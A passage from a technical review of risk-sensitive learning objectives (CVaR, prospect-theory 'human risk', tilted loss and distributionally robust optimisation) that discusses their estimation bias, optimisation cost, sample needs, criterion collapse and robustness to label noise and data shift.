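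With real people, the same behaviour can have several explanations. Someone who avoids a 5% chance of a collision as if it were 11% may overweight small probabilities. Or they may think the other person is careless and put the true chance at 11%, or mind a collision 2.2 times as much as the experimenter assumed. All three lead to the same path, because each multiplies the expected loss by 2.2. An experimenter can tell them apart only by stating the probability of a failure, varying it, and fixing the loss a failure causes.

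### Choosing between models

An experiment of that kind could tell people how often each of two models fails and what they would lose from a failure, then let them choose one. The loss could be minutes of tedious correction work instead of money. The human risk values already calculated with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 suggest which pairs of models to use. The last column shows the mixture of 93% average loss and 7% CVaR over the worst tenth.

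| Choice | Expected loss favours | Human risk favours | CVaR mixture favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 100 in 5% of cases, or 7 every time | Variable model | Steady model | Steady model |
| Loses 100 in 95% of cases, or 90 every time | Steady model | Variable model | Steady model |
| Loses nothing in 10% of cases and 10 in the rest, or 8.5 every time | Steady model | Variable model | Steady model |

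The first pair tests whether people want more caution than the average provides. The other two test whether they also want a readiness to gamble when a large loss is likely and extra weight for lucky results, the two features that distinguish human risk from the mixture. If people choose the variable model in the first pair as well, neither human risk nor the mixture has much claim to be human-aligned.

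Each pair needs a riskless version, as Oprea's lotteries did, and one is easy to build here. One group would bear the loss from a single randomly drawn prediction. Another would bear the total loss from a batch of 100 predictions in which failures occur exactly as often as stated. In the first pair's batch, the total loss is 500 for the variable model and 700 for the steady one, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing the steady model there. In the other two pairs, the steady model has the lower total loss. Reminding participants that the total is fixed, as Bernheim and colleagues did, would guard against confusion.

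Some subjects should learn the models' failure rates by using the models instead of reading about the rates, and some should come back after a few months. About 200 people per group would usually be enough to tell a 60% preference from an even split, so the whole design would need fewer subjects than Bernheim and colleagues recruited.

If people showed the same preferences for a batch of draws as for a single draw, the preferences would be mistakes about how outcomes add up, and a developer should keep training on average loss. If the preferences appeared only for the single draw, and appeared there again months later, they would be a risk attitude that a model could copy, at least for users who depend on one prediction at a time.

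## What it costs to estimate and optimise these objectives

If such an experiment found a risk attitude worth copying, training a model on it could require more data, more computation or a different algorithm than training on the average loss. The extra requirements depend largely on how much weight the objective puts on a few examples.

Most training works on small random batches of examples. Each example contributes the same amount to the batch's average gradient whichever other examples are in the batch, so the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, meaning that its errors average out over many batches. The batch's average loss is also an unbiased estimate. For example, M1 loses 100 on 5% of examples and nothing on the rest. In a batch of 20, it has no failures 36% of the time, giving an average loss of 0, and one failure 38% of the time, giving an average of 5. Otherwise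 it has two or more failures, and the average is at least 10. The mean of these averages over all batches is exactly 5, which is M1's expected loss.

### What small batches do to the tail

Rank-based measures don't have this property. M1's CVaR over the worst 5% is 100. In a batch of 20, the worst 5% is a single example, so the estimate is 100 if the batch contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and it averages 64 across batches. In a batch of 200, the tail has ten examples and the estimate averages 88. Batches with fewer than ten failures pull the average down, and batches with more can't offset them because the estimate never exceeds 100. With batches of 2,000, the average is still 96.

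*Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2020) explains why batch estimates of CVaR generally come out too low. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR takes a minimum over a threshold η. Each batch's estimate uses the η that gives the lowest value for that batch, so the average of these estimates can't exceed the minimum for all the data together.

Despite the bias, training still optimises a spectral risk measure. The average of the worst loss in a batch of 20 gives a loss at rank p (from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst) a weight of 20 × p^19. That weight is 20 at the top, 7.5 at the 95th percentile and 2.7 at the 90th, whereas true CVaR has a weight of 20 above the 95th percentile and 0 below it. The developer therefore gets a milder and smoother measure than the one they chose, and changing the batch size changes how heavily the measure weights the worst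 losses.

Small batches distort human risk less, because its weights range only from 0.3 to 2.4 (with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, as before). In batches of 20, M1's human risk averages 10.1 instead of 11.0. For the reversed gamble, which has a 95% chance of losing 100, it averages 89.9 instead of 89.0. Both errors are towards the ordinary average. If each example is weighted by the rise in the weighting curve across its rank, using batches of 20 has the same effect as raising b from 0.3 to 0.4, and using batches of five has the same effect as raising it to 0.66.

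### Reducing the bias

One remedy is to adjust η gradually along with the model instead of choosing a new η for each batch. While η is fixed, η + (L − η)₊/α is an ordinary average over examples, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. For M1 with α = 5% and η = 50, a batch of 20 gives an estimate of 50 if it has no failures, 100 if it has one, 150 if it has two, and so on, and these estimates average 100. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues usually got better results in risk-averse fine-tuning by predicting a threshold than by selecting the lowest rewards.

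The gradient is still noisy when the threshold η is learned. With α = 5%, a batch of 20 contains on average one example whose loss is above η. About 36% of batches contain none, and these give no gradient for updating the model.

Larger batches reduce both problems but require more computation per step. M1's bias falls by only about two-thirds with each tenfold increase in batch size, but M1 is a difficult case because its losses jump from 0 to 100 exactly at the edge of the tail. With α = 10%, batches of 20 already give an average estimate of 45, compared with a true value of 50.

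A developer can also rank each loss against a larger set than the current batch, either by sorting the whole training set occasionally or by keeping a record of recent losses. This suits human risk, which no single threshold can define, but the stored ranks go out of date as the model changes. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* avoids stale ranks by sorting every loss at every step, and leaves small batches to future work. Sorting is fast, but the program must first compute all the losses. With a million examples, each step runs the model on 10,000 times as many examples as it would with batches of 100.

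Smoothing the objective reduces the bias of small-batch estimates if the smoothing is strong enough. At t = 0.01, M1's tilted loss is 8.2, and estimates from batches of 20 average 8.0. At t = 0.1, the tilted loss is 70, but the estimates average only 47. Minimising the average of exp(tL) selects the same model, and batches give an unbiased estimate of that average. But at t = 0.1, exp(tL) is about 22,000 times as large for each of M1's failures as for a success, so the unbiased estimate is extremely noisy.

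Lee and colleagues also tried penalising the variance of the losses in a batch instead of the tail losses, because every example helps to estimate the variance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this did better than minimising CVaR in batches.

For moderate tails, the bias may be too small to matter. Xiao and colleagues minimised CVaR over the worst 20%, first with batches of 64 and then with a method that uses all the data. On one dataset with logistic loss, the final values were 0.6523 and 0.6522, and both models were about 95.7% accurate.

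### One minimum or several

The shape of an objective affects how hard it is to minimise, even with a perfect estimate. CVaR, like every coherent measure, keeps a convex loss convex, but human risk does not, because its weights fall and then rise as losses increase.

Suppose a model has to choose one number, θ, to predict for everyone. The right answer is 0 for a third of the examples and 1 for another third, and the loss is the squared error. The last third always have a loss of 10, whatever θ is. Average loss has a single minimum at θ = 0.5, and so does CVaR over the worst two-thirds. Under human risk, the third with the lowest losses gets 44% of the weight and the middle third gets 13%. Leaving out the hopeless third, which adds a constant, human risk for θ up to 0.5 is

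0.437 × θ² + 0.126 × (1 − θ)².

The human risk is smallest at θ = 0.22 and, by symmetry, at θ = 0.78, with a local maximum at 0.5. Serving one group well and the other badly therefore gives a lower human risk than treating them alike, and which group does better depends on where training starts. This is undesirable in an objective originally motivated partly by fairness.

CVaR's advantage here is clearest for linear models, but human risk's extra weight on the best-served group remains in a neural network too.

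### A general method for ranked losses

Leqi and colleagues minimised human risk by reweighting gradients, but gave no proof that the procedure converges. For linear classifiers, Xiao and colleagues developed an alternative that works with any fixed set of non-negative rank weights. It adapts the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into two easier ones whose solutions are gradually brought into agreement.

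The model gives each example a score z, which is higher the more wrong the model is about that example, and the loss rises with z. The method temporarily lets these scores differ from what the model can produce. Each round has four steps:

1. Sort the examples by their current scores, after applying the correction from step 4 of the previous round.
2. Find new scores that reduce the weighted loss without moving far from the current ones, keeping the examples in the same order.
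3. Refit the model so that its own scores come as close as possible to the new ones.
4. Record the remaining mismatch and use it as a correction in the next round.

The second step handles the ranking problem by fixing the order of the examples. Each example then has a known weight, and the step is convex even for human risk. Fixing the order does not make the solution worse, because any set of new scores moves the examples least when it is assigned in their existing order.

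To solve this step, the program first finds the best new score for each example separately. Suppose three neighbours get 0.9, 0.7 and 1.2. The first two are in the wrong order, so the program merges them and gives them one shared score between 0.7 and 0.9. It keeps merging until no neighbours are out of order. The third step is ordinary least squares if the model has the usual squared penalty on large parameters.

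Xiao and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to satisfy the conditions for a minimum within a tolerance ε grows no faster than 1/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples the bound. If the penalty has sharp corners, they can smooth it and drop one of their assumptions, but the bound then grows as 1/ε⁴. Neither result guarantees finding the best minimum when there are several.

The proof has a gap for the version of human risk that they tested, which uses the 1992 curves with a reference point. An example's weight can change when its score crosses that point, so the second step is no longer convex, and they assume that this step never makes the objective worse. The original cubic curve doesn't have this problem because it has no reference point and gives each rank a fixed weight.

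The sorting step can also be slow. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. The face-image experiment had about 5,900 training examples, so each of up to 300 rounds could require about 34 million comparisons. With a million examples, each round could require a trillion.

In that experiment, ADMM reached 78% accuracy, compared with 63% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. But a stochastic method with less noisy gradients reached 74%, so much of the gap came from how the ordinary version was run. The step size may be one cause. Xiao and colleagues considered five step sizes for the stochastic methods and used the smallest, which was roughly 100 times smaller than the next, so a value between the two might have worked better.

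Another test used a loss that ignores the examples with the lowest and highest losses. On artificial data with 1,000 examples, ADMM took 11 seconds and an older method took 126. With 10,000 examples, ADMM took 222 seconds and the older method took 154. The reported objective values were far lower with ADMM, but on the smaller dataset the two methods' accuracies were 76% and 77%, so optimising the objective better doesn't necessarily produce a better classifier.

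### How much data the tail needs

A model may do well on the training sample by luck. Uniform convergence guarantees that, with enough data, the estimated risk of every model in a family is close to its true risk, so the model with the lowest estimated risk is nearly the best. According to *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, Khim and colleagues proved such a result in 2020 for rank-weighted losses, including those with CPT weights.

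Lee and colleagues proved one for optimised certainty equivalents, a family of measures with the form

the minimum over η of η + E[φ(L − η)].

The function φ sets the penalty for losses above the threshold. CVaR uses a straight line with slope 1/α above zero, and the tilted loss uses an exponential. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability 1 − δ the estimation error for every model is at most

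s × [2R + M × (2 + √ln(2/δ)) / √n],

where s is the steepest slope of φ and R measures how flexible the family of models is. For the average, s is 1. For CVaR it is 1/α, so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/α².

For losses between 0 and 100, and with R left out, the bound gives 95% confidence of an error no larger than 5 with about 6,100 examples for the average and 2.5 million for CVaR over the worst 5%. These numbers are sufficient, but real problems usually need far fewer. A sample of n examples has αn in its tail, so if the spread of losses within the tail stays about the same as α shrinks, the number needed grows only as 1/α.

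*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* takes a different route. It proves that the whole loss distribution can be estimated accurately for every model at once. Any measure computed from that distribution is then accurate too, with an error proportional to its largest weight. This allows a comparison between the objectives in the earlier sections:

| Measure | Largest weight | Examples needed, relative to the average |
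|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| 93% average, 7% CVaR over the worst tenth | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Human risk, b = 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Human curve without the extra weight on good outcomes | 3.7 | 14 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst twentieth | 20 | 400 |

Human risk is hard to optimise but takes fairly few examples to estimate, whereas CVaR is easier to optimise but takes more examples to estimate. The mixture is convex and also takes few examples to estimate. Human risk's place in the table depends on using the cubic curve. The 1992 curve puts no upper limit on the weights, and by a similar argument, halving the error with it could take 7.5 times as many examples, instead of the usual four.

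One sample is enough to judge many models by many measures. The paper compares five image classifiers that each label about 69% or 70% of 50,000 test images correctly. ResNet-18 has the lowest average loss, at 1.247 against 1.283 for GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet has the lowest human risk with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, at 1.336 against 1.382 for ResNet-18. Using human risk only to choose between models trained to minimise average loss would avoid most of the optimisation problems. However, the guarantee that one sample is enough requires losses with an upper limit, and cross-entropy has none unless the developer caps it.

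A small α can be a poor choice even when the objective is estimated accurately. In the same paper, a logistic regression trained on the worst 5% of losses in a simple two-class problem gave almost every example a probability near 0.5. This avoids large losses but makes the predictions nearly useless.

### Decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a series of decisions, and its return is the total reward it collects in one run. To estimate the CPT value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a program runs the policy many times, sorts the returns, and weights each by its rank, separately for gains and losses. If one run in ten earns 100 and the others earn nothing, the average return is 10, but the CPT estimate is 18.6 using the 1992 curve for gains and leaving out the value function.

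Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. The usual method of working backwards from the last decision fails because the CPT value of a total is not the sum of the CPT values of its parts. Ramasubramanian and colleagues make the method work by applying CPT to each period's cost, but this changes the objective. An agent that cares about the total may need to take risks when it is below its reference point and avoid them when it is above, so its choices must depend on what it has earned so far. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* proves that when rewards are predictable from the situation and the action, the agent needs to know only its current situation, the time and its total so far.

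The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose option A pays 40 half the time and option B pays 100 a tenth of the time, and both pay nothing otherwise. With the same curve and no value function, A is worth 16.8 and B is worth 18.6. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 20.6, because it gives a 5% chance of 100, which the curve weights as 13%. An agent that maximises expected utility never gains from tossing a coin.

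In 2016, Prashanth and colleagues proposed optimising CPT value by perturbation. The program nudges all the policy's parameters at once in a random direction, estimates the CPT value again, and infers the slope from the change. This requires only value estimates, so it works for any system that can be run repeatedly. But the nudge has to be small, which magnifies errors in those estimates. If the parameters move by 0.1 each way and each estimate may be off by 1, the slope may be off by 10. The number of runs needed also grows with the number of parameters, which makes the method unsuitable for large neural networks.

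The newer paper derives the gradient directly. Standard policy-gradient methods make the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the run's return. For gains, the CPT version replaces the return R with

φ(R) = ∫ w′(P(u > z)) dz, for z from 0 to u(R),

where u is the value function and w the weighting function. Each unit of value therefore counts according to the slope of the weighting curve at the probability of getting more than that. Using the cubic curve and no value function, a run that earns 100 when only a tenth of runs do so counts as 164.

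These probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates them from a second set of runs. This makes the gradient biased, but the bias disappears as the second set grows. The number of runs needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The analysis does not cover the 1992 curve at its endpoints, where the slope is infinite, and the paper suggests trimming them. Trimming again leaves out the very rare outcomes to which the curve gives the most extra weight.

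In the paper's first experiment, an agent chose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. The CPT agent took the sure 2, but took the gamble when the payoffs became losses. An agent with a fixed aversion to risk chose the sure option both times. The CPT agent's choices match a well-known human pattern, which the value function alone can produce. With the experiment's exponent of 0.6, the sure 2 is worth 1.52 and the gamble 1.31 before any probability weighting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about probability weighting, the part of CPT that makes optimisation difficult.

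The second experiment compared the two algorithms on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9. The policy gradient scaled better to the larger grids, as theory predicts. A third experiment trained agents to trade Bitcoin. Lower reference points gave higher CPT returns, partly because lowering the reference point turns losses into gains even if the agent trades the same way.

Both algorithms can get stuck where the gradient is zero but the policy is not the best one. For the policy gradient, getting twice as close to such a point takes up to 16 times as many runs. In 2025, Pachal and colleagues proposed a method that also uses the curvature of the objective. It takes up to eight times as many runs to get twice as close, and it avoids some zero-gradient points that aren't local optima. It applies to measures that distort probabilities but, unlike CPT, don't treat gains and losses separately.

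*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies agents that apply one of Lee and colleagues' measures at each step. It shows that if the utility function is undefined for some outcomes, no fixed number of samples can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. The worst possible loss is a measure of this kind, with an infinite penalty for any loss above the threshold. It counts a failure that happens once in a billion steps as much as a common one, and an agent may never see that failure during training. CVaR's penalty is finite for every α above zero, so this result does not apply to it, although a very small α still requires a very large sample.

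## Whether the new objectives make models more robust

The extra data and computation would be worthwhile if the resulting models failed less often on rare groups or performed better when the data changed. For classifiers judged by their error rate, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that they will.

### When every mistake counts the same

When every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, a classifier's error rate p determines every risk measure of its losses. CVaR over the worst fraction α is

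min(1, p/α),

because mistakes make up a share p/α of the tail until they fill it completely. Human risk is

1 − w(1 − p),

which is the weight that the curve gives to the worst fraction p of examples. With α = 10%, CVaR is 0.4 for an error rate of 4% and 0.6 for an error rate of 6%. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, human risk is about 0.09 and 0.13. Neither formula ever falls as p rises, so neither measure can favour the classifier that makes more mistakes.

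However, CVaR can produce ties between classifiers with different error rates. At α = 10%, error rates of 12% and 30% both give a CVaR of 1, so minimising CVaR directly could leave a developer with the worse classifier. Human risk has no such ties because its curve rises everywhere.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved a result of this kind for DRO. Its adversary can reweight examples freely within a fixed f-divergence (a family of distances that includes the KL divergence) of the training data. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gave the formula for CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) named the effect "criterion collapse" and extended it to value-at-risk, the tilted loss and many other measures. All these results require losses that take only two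 values, and the proof by Zhai and colleagues also requires a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input.

Collapse affects tuning as well as training. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who chooses settings by the worst-case error rate on validation data will end up with the same settings as one who chooses by plain accuracy.

### Smooth losses and limited models

Training normally uses a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which takes many values. Collapse can still happen if the model is flexible enough for its answer to each input to be set separately. Hu and colleagues proved this for DRO with the usual surrogates, assuming an unlimited choice of models and exact knowledge of the data distribution. Holland proved it for the tilted loss with positive t and for related measures, but his proof does not cover CVaR, which ignores differences between losses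 below its threshold.

To see why, take an input whose label is "yes" 70% of the time. A model that leans towards "yes" has a higher loss on the "no" cases, so DRO gives those cases extra weight and the model becomes less confident. But its prediction stays "yes", as it would under ERM, because if the model reached even odds, both labels would have the same loss and therefore the same weight.

Real models have to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, so the objective can change their predictions. Hu and colleagues showed that, for models with a single numerical output, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM training could settle with a steeper loss, one that grows faster as predictions get worse. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

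Holland gives an example in which avoiding collapse does harm. The developer can choose between only two classifiers. Suppose 95% of the data are ordinary points and 5% are outliers. With the outliers placed as in Holland's illustration, the losses are:

| | Loss on ordinary points | Loss on outliers | Error rate | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.13 | 4.02 | 5% | 4.02 |
| Classifier 2 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 95% | 2.13 |

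CVaR over the worst 5% favours the classifier that is wrong 95% of the time. So a model trained on a new objective has to be better than the ERM model at something the developer cares about, not just different from it.

### Networks that fit every example

A large neural network can often bring its loss on every training example close to zero, which leaves little for reweighting to act on. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the consequences for every method that repeatedly assigns weights to examples and minimises the weighted loss. These methods include DRO and CVaR, and would include EHRM. Ravikumar co-wrote both this paper and the human-risk paper.

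A small example shows the main idea. A linear model has three parameters, all starting at 0, and two training examples:

- features (1, 0, 0), target 3
- features (0, 1, 1), target 4.

With squared loss, each gradient step adds some multiple of the first feature vector and some multiple of the second. The parameters therefore always have the form (c, d, d), and only (3, 2, 2) has that form and fits both targets. If the second example has ten times the weight, d reaches 2 sooner, but training still ends at (3, 2, 2). The setting (3, 4, 0) fits the data equally well and might work better on new examples, but training cannot reach it with any choice of example weights.

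Zhai and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in very wide neural networks trained with squared loss. For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss, the parameters keep growing, but their direction converges to the one that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The example weights do not affect that direction as long as they converge to positive values.

They illustrated the linear case with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with ERM, with equal weight on the two digits, and with Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the larger loss. All three methods produced the same parameters.

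Regularisation, a penalty for moving the parameters far from their starting point, can make the weights matter again, but only by stopping the network from fitting its training data. In the six-image test, a small penalty made no difference. With a penalty 100 times larger, the three methods gave different models, but the training loss no longer reached zero. In the wide networks, if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

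Stopping training early has a similar effect. Zhai and colleagues accept that DRO methods can beat ERM this way on some easy tasks. But they cite two broad comparisons from 2021 in which reweighting methods usually failed to beat ERM on realistic data, even with early stopping.

The theory describes networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models during training, and practical networks may learn differently. If, as the theory predicts, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point but not on the examples' weights, a developer could instead collect more data or start from a better pretrained model. Another option is a loss that shrinks more slowly as predictions improve, which has made the weights matter again in linear classifiers.

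### Choosing a model at random

Zhai and colleagues avoid criterion collapse by training several models and picking one at random for each prediction. Suppose there are five models, each 90% accurate, and no two make a mistake on the same example. Any single model has a CVaR of 1 over the worst tenth of examples, because it gets all of them wrong. If one of the five is picked at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 20% on any example, so the CVaR of these chances is 0.2. The average error rate is still 10%.

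Their method builds the models by boosting, a standard way of training models in sequence:

1. Train a first model by ERM.
2. Raise the weight of each example according to how many of the models so far got it wrong.
3. Train another model on the reweighted data, and repeat.
4. Use validation data to choose the probability of picking each model so that CVaR is as low as possible.

On four datasets, including COMPAS and CIFAR-10, the random ensemble had a much lower CVaR than a single ERM model when α was small. When α was large, the last step put almost all the probability on the first ERM model. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as ERM.

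How much this helps depends on who uses the model. Suppose a speech recogniser always fails for a tenth of its users. If half of the users instead had a one-in-five chance of failure each time, nobody would be certain to fail, and anyone could try again. But people who depend on a single prediction would still face, on average, a one-in-ten chance of a mistake. CVaR also goes back to about 1 if the developer computes it from the mistakes that actually occur rather than from each example's chance of a mistake. Zhai and colleagues also warn that people could exploit the randomness, for example by applying for a credit card repeatedly until the system approves them.

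In the five-model example, a majority vote would work better than picking a model at random. At least four of the five models are right about every case, so the vote would never be wrong. The published comparisons are only with a single model and with other random ensembles, so they do not show whether random selection is better than voting once a developer has trained 30 models.

### Letting the adversary change only groups

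Hu and colleagues instead let the adversary change only how common each group in the data is. The developer defines the groups, which might be classes or places of collection.

Suppose two classes are equally common. Classifier A is wrong on 2% of one class and 18% of the other, and classifier B is wrong on 11% of each. A's average error is 10%, so an adversary that reweights individual mistakes cannot make A look worse than B. But if the adversary reweights whole classes instead, and can increase A's harder class from 50% to 85% of the data, A's error rises to 15.6% while B's stays at 11%. For one common measure of the distance between the original and reweighted class proportions, the worst-case error is the average error plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the class errors, as long as the adversary's changes are not too large.

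Hu and colleagues compared three ways of training linear classifiers, using 50 random splits of each dataset. These are some of their results when the groups are classes:

| Error rate (%) | ERM | DRO over examples | DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, unchanged data | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| Adult, worst class proportions | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter, unchanged data | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
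| Letter, worst class proportions | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage, unchanged data | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Satimage, worst class proportions | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Eight of the 12 comparisons used classes as the groups, and four used finer categories. DRO over examples had a higher error rate than ERM on unchanged data in all 12, and did better than ERM under the worst group proportions in only two. DRO over groups did better than ERM under the worst proportions in 11, but had a higher error rate on unchanged data in all but one.

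This is good evidence that group information helps, but the test favours the group method because the test allows the same range of changes in group proportions as the training objective. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, ERM with equal total weight on each class, which uses the same group labels and needs no adversary.

DRO doesn't need groups if some mistakes are worse than others, as they are when a model predicts a price or a reward model scores the harmfulness of text. It then no longer collapses to minimizing expected loss, which is one reason risk-averse fine-tuning could raise the lowest rewards. Hu and colleagues agree that DRO can make a regression model more robust if training and testing use the same loss, but they add that it can also make the model extremely sensitive to outliers.

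### Rare examples and wrong labels

That sensitivity is hard to avoid, because a large loss can mean two different things. The example may come from a rare group that the model serves badly, or its label may be wrong. A rule that uses only losses treats both cases alike. The formulas for CVaR and human risk with two-valued losses also give the share of total weight that goes to the hardest examples:

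| Objective | Hardest 2% | Hardest 5% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 93% average, 7% CVaR over the worst tenth | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| Human risk, b = 0.3 | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 20% | 50% | 100% |

If the hardest 5% of examples are a rare group with correct labels, CVaR gives that group half of the total weight, which may be what the developer wants. If those examples are mislabelled, half of the weight goes to wrong labels.

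We can calculate how much damage this does in a simple case. Suppose a fraction ε of labels are wrong, the task is otherwise easy, and the model gives the true answer the same probability q on every example. Under ERM with cross-entropy, the best q is 1 − ε. Under CVaR, the examples with wrong labels fill a share ε/α of the tail, so the best q is

1 − ε/α,

until q reaches one half, where it stays. With α = 10% and 5% of labels wrong, the best a CVaR model can do is give every answer even odds. In the same situation, the best q is 0.95 under ERM, 0.92 under the mixture and 0.89 under human risk.

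An experiment by Wong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *RiskyZoo*, agrees well with this calculation. They drew 2,000 training points from two slightly overlapping clouds, flipped some of the labels, trained logistic regressions with different objectives, and tested the models on 2,000 correctly labeled points. Their "30% noise" setting flipped 21% of the labels in one class and 9% in the other, or about 15% overall. The columns below use the overall shares.

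| Objective | Accuracy, 10% flipped | Accuracy, 15% flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Average test loss, 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 95% | 95% | 94% | 0.35 |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 91% | 62% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Human risk, a = 0.4, b = 0.8 | 95% | 95% | 93% | 0.41 |
| Tilted loss, t = −0.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Average without the highest and lowest 30% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 0.17 |

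CVaR fails when 15% of labels are wrong, enough to fill half of the 30% tail it trains on. Its loss of 0.69 is what a model gets by assigning each answer a probability of 50%. Human risk still works, although with b = 0.8 it is a mild version, close to the average loss. The two objectives that give large losses less weight have the lowest test losses in the table.

### When the data change

The same library of tests includes a case that favours CVaR. The two classes occupy opposite corners of a square. In the test data the first class has five times as many points as the second, but in the training data the second class makes up 90%. Wong and colleagues again trained logistic regressions:

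| Objective | Test accuracy | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 20% | 1.29 |
| Human risk, a = 0.4, b = 0 | 28% | 0.83 |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | 41% | 0.69 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 59% | 0.66 |

Wong and colleagues emphasise that CVaR's accuracy is about three times that of ERM. But the CVaR model's loss of 0.66 is only slightly better than the 0.69 from giving every answer even odds, and always guessing the first class would be right about 83% of the time. A straight boundary cannot separate classes arranged this way. The ERM model mostly predicted the class that was common in training, while the CVaR model mostly gave the two classes similar probabilities. Weighting the classes equally under ERM should also have removed most of the bias towards the common class, but Wong and colleagues did not test this.

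Wong and colleagues also repeated the artificial minority-group test from the 2019 human-risk paper and found the same pattern. The tilted loss, like human risk, fell between CVaR and ERM.

Outliers can cancel the benefit on larger tasks with rare subgroups. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO performed relatively poorly on such tasks and that its results were highly unstable, partly because it is sensitive to outliers. They propose ignoring a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applying DRO to the rest, which they report improves performance and makes training more stable on large datasets.

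However, if a rare group has higher losses than the mislabelled examples, this filter discards the group first. The filter also relies on the current model's losses, so it may discard good data if the model has learned the wrong pattern. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

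Knowing who labelled each example can help where losses alone cannot. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* reports a test on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated annotators, 20 who were always right and 80 who labelled at random. Applying a tilted loss with negative t to the losses grouped by annotator reduced the influence of the random annotators. It did about as well as a method that was given the list of reliable annotators in advance.

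The tilted loss can also be applied at two levels. A negative t within each group reduces the weight of examples that fit badly, and a positive t across groups raises the weight of groups that do badly as a whole. On an HIV dataset with unbalanced classes and noisy labels, this combination beat methods designed for only one of the two problems. It depends on the developer being able to identify the groups and on errors being a minority within each group. If one group has especially unreliable labels, the positive t will give more weight to that group's errors.

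### A fairer comparison

Most of this evidence is dated because it comes from linear models or from image networks that are small by current standards. The theory of reweighting suggests that the pretrained weights a modern model starts from could matter more than the training objective.

Holland ran one of the more careful comparisons, training networks on four image datasets with CVaR, DRO, the tilted loss and two methods that stop the training loss from falling too far. He tried ten settings for each method and ran five trials. When he chose each method's setting by validation accuracy, test accuracy was essentially the same for all of them. For the tilted loss, the chosen setting in every trial was t = 0, which makes it the same as ERM. But Holland did not measure performance on rare groups or changed data, and tuning for average accuracy makes a benefit elsewhere unlikely to appear.

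A test of robustness would need four changes. First, ERM should get the same tuning budget as the other objectives, including the choice of when to stop training and how strongly to regularise, since both affect rare groups. Second, the comparison should include ERM with equal weight for each class or known group. Third, the researchers should tune on some kinds of shift and test on others, because otherwise the test favours whichever method is best tuned to a shift already used in tuning. Fourth, they should vary the size of the rare group and the share of wrong labels separately. With a rare group of 5% and correct labels, CVaR over the worst tenth should help. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, CVaR should do badly, and the mixture and human risk should lose much less.

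The test set needs enough examples from the rare group to detect a difference between models. If two models are each about 80% accurate on that group, it takes roughly 3,200 examples for a difference of two percentage points to equal two standard errors.

The comparison should cover settings with and without group labels. If the developer has labels, CVaR and human risk must beat simple reweighting by group to be worth using. Without labels, such reweighting is impossible, so beating well-tuned ERM would be enough. But then nobody can check whether the examples with the largest losses come from a neglected group or from careless annotators.

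## Whether the new objectives make models more predictable

A model is predictable in one sense if its losses stay within a known range. Developers may want to know how large the worst losses will be even if they can't find out why those losses occur. Predictability can also mean that people can anticipate what the model will do next, that it keeps to its own plan, or that an attitude it learned in training holds in a new situation. A training objective can improve one of these kinds of predictability and make another worse.

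### A narrower spread of losses

A model whose loss varies little is easier to plan around, but not all of the new objectives favour such a model. Human risk (with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, as before) ranks a model with a loss of 0 on 10% of examples and 10 on the rest above one with a loss of 8.5 on every example, because it gives extra weight to the examples with no loss. A developer who wants steady losses therefore has a reason to avoid human risk.

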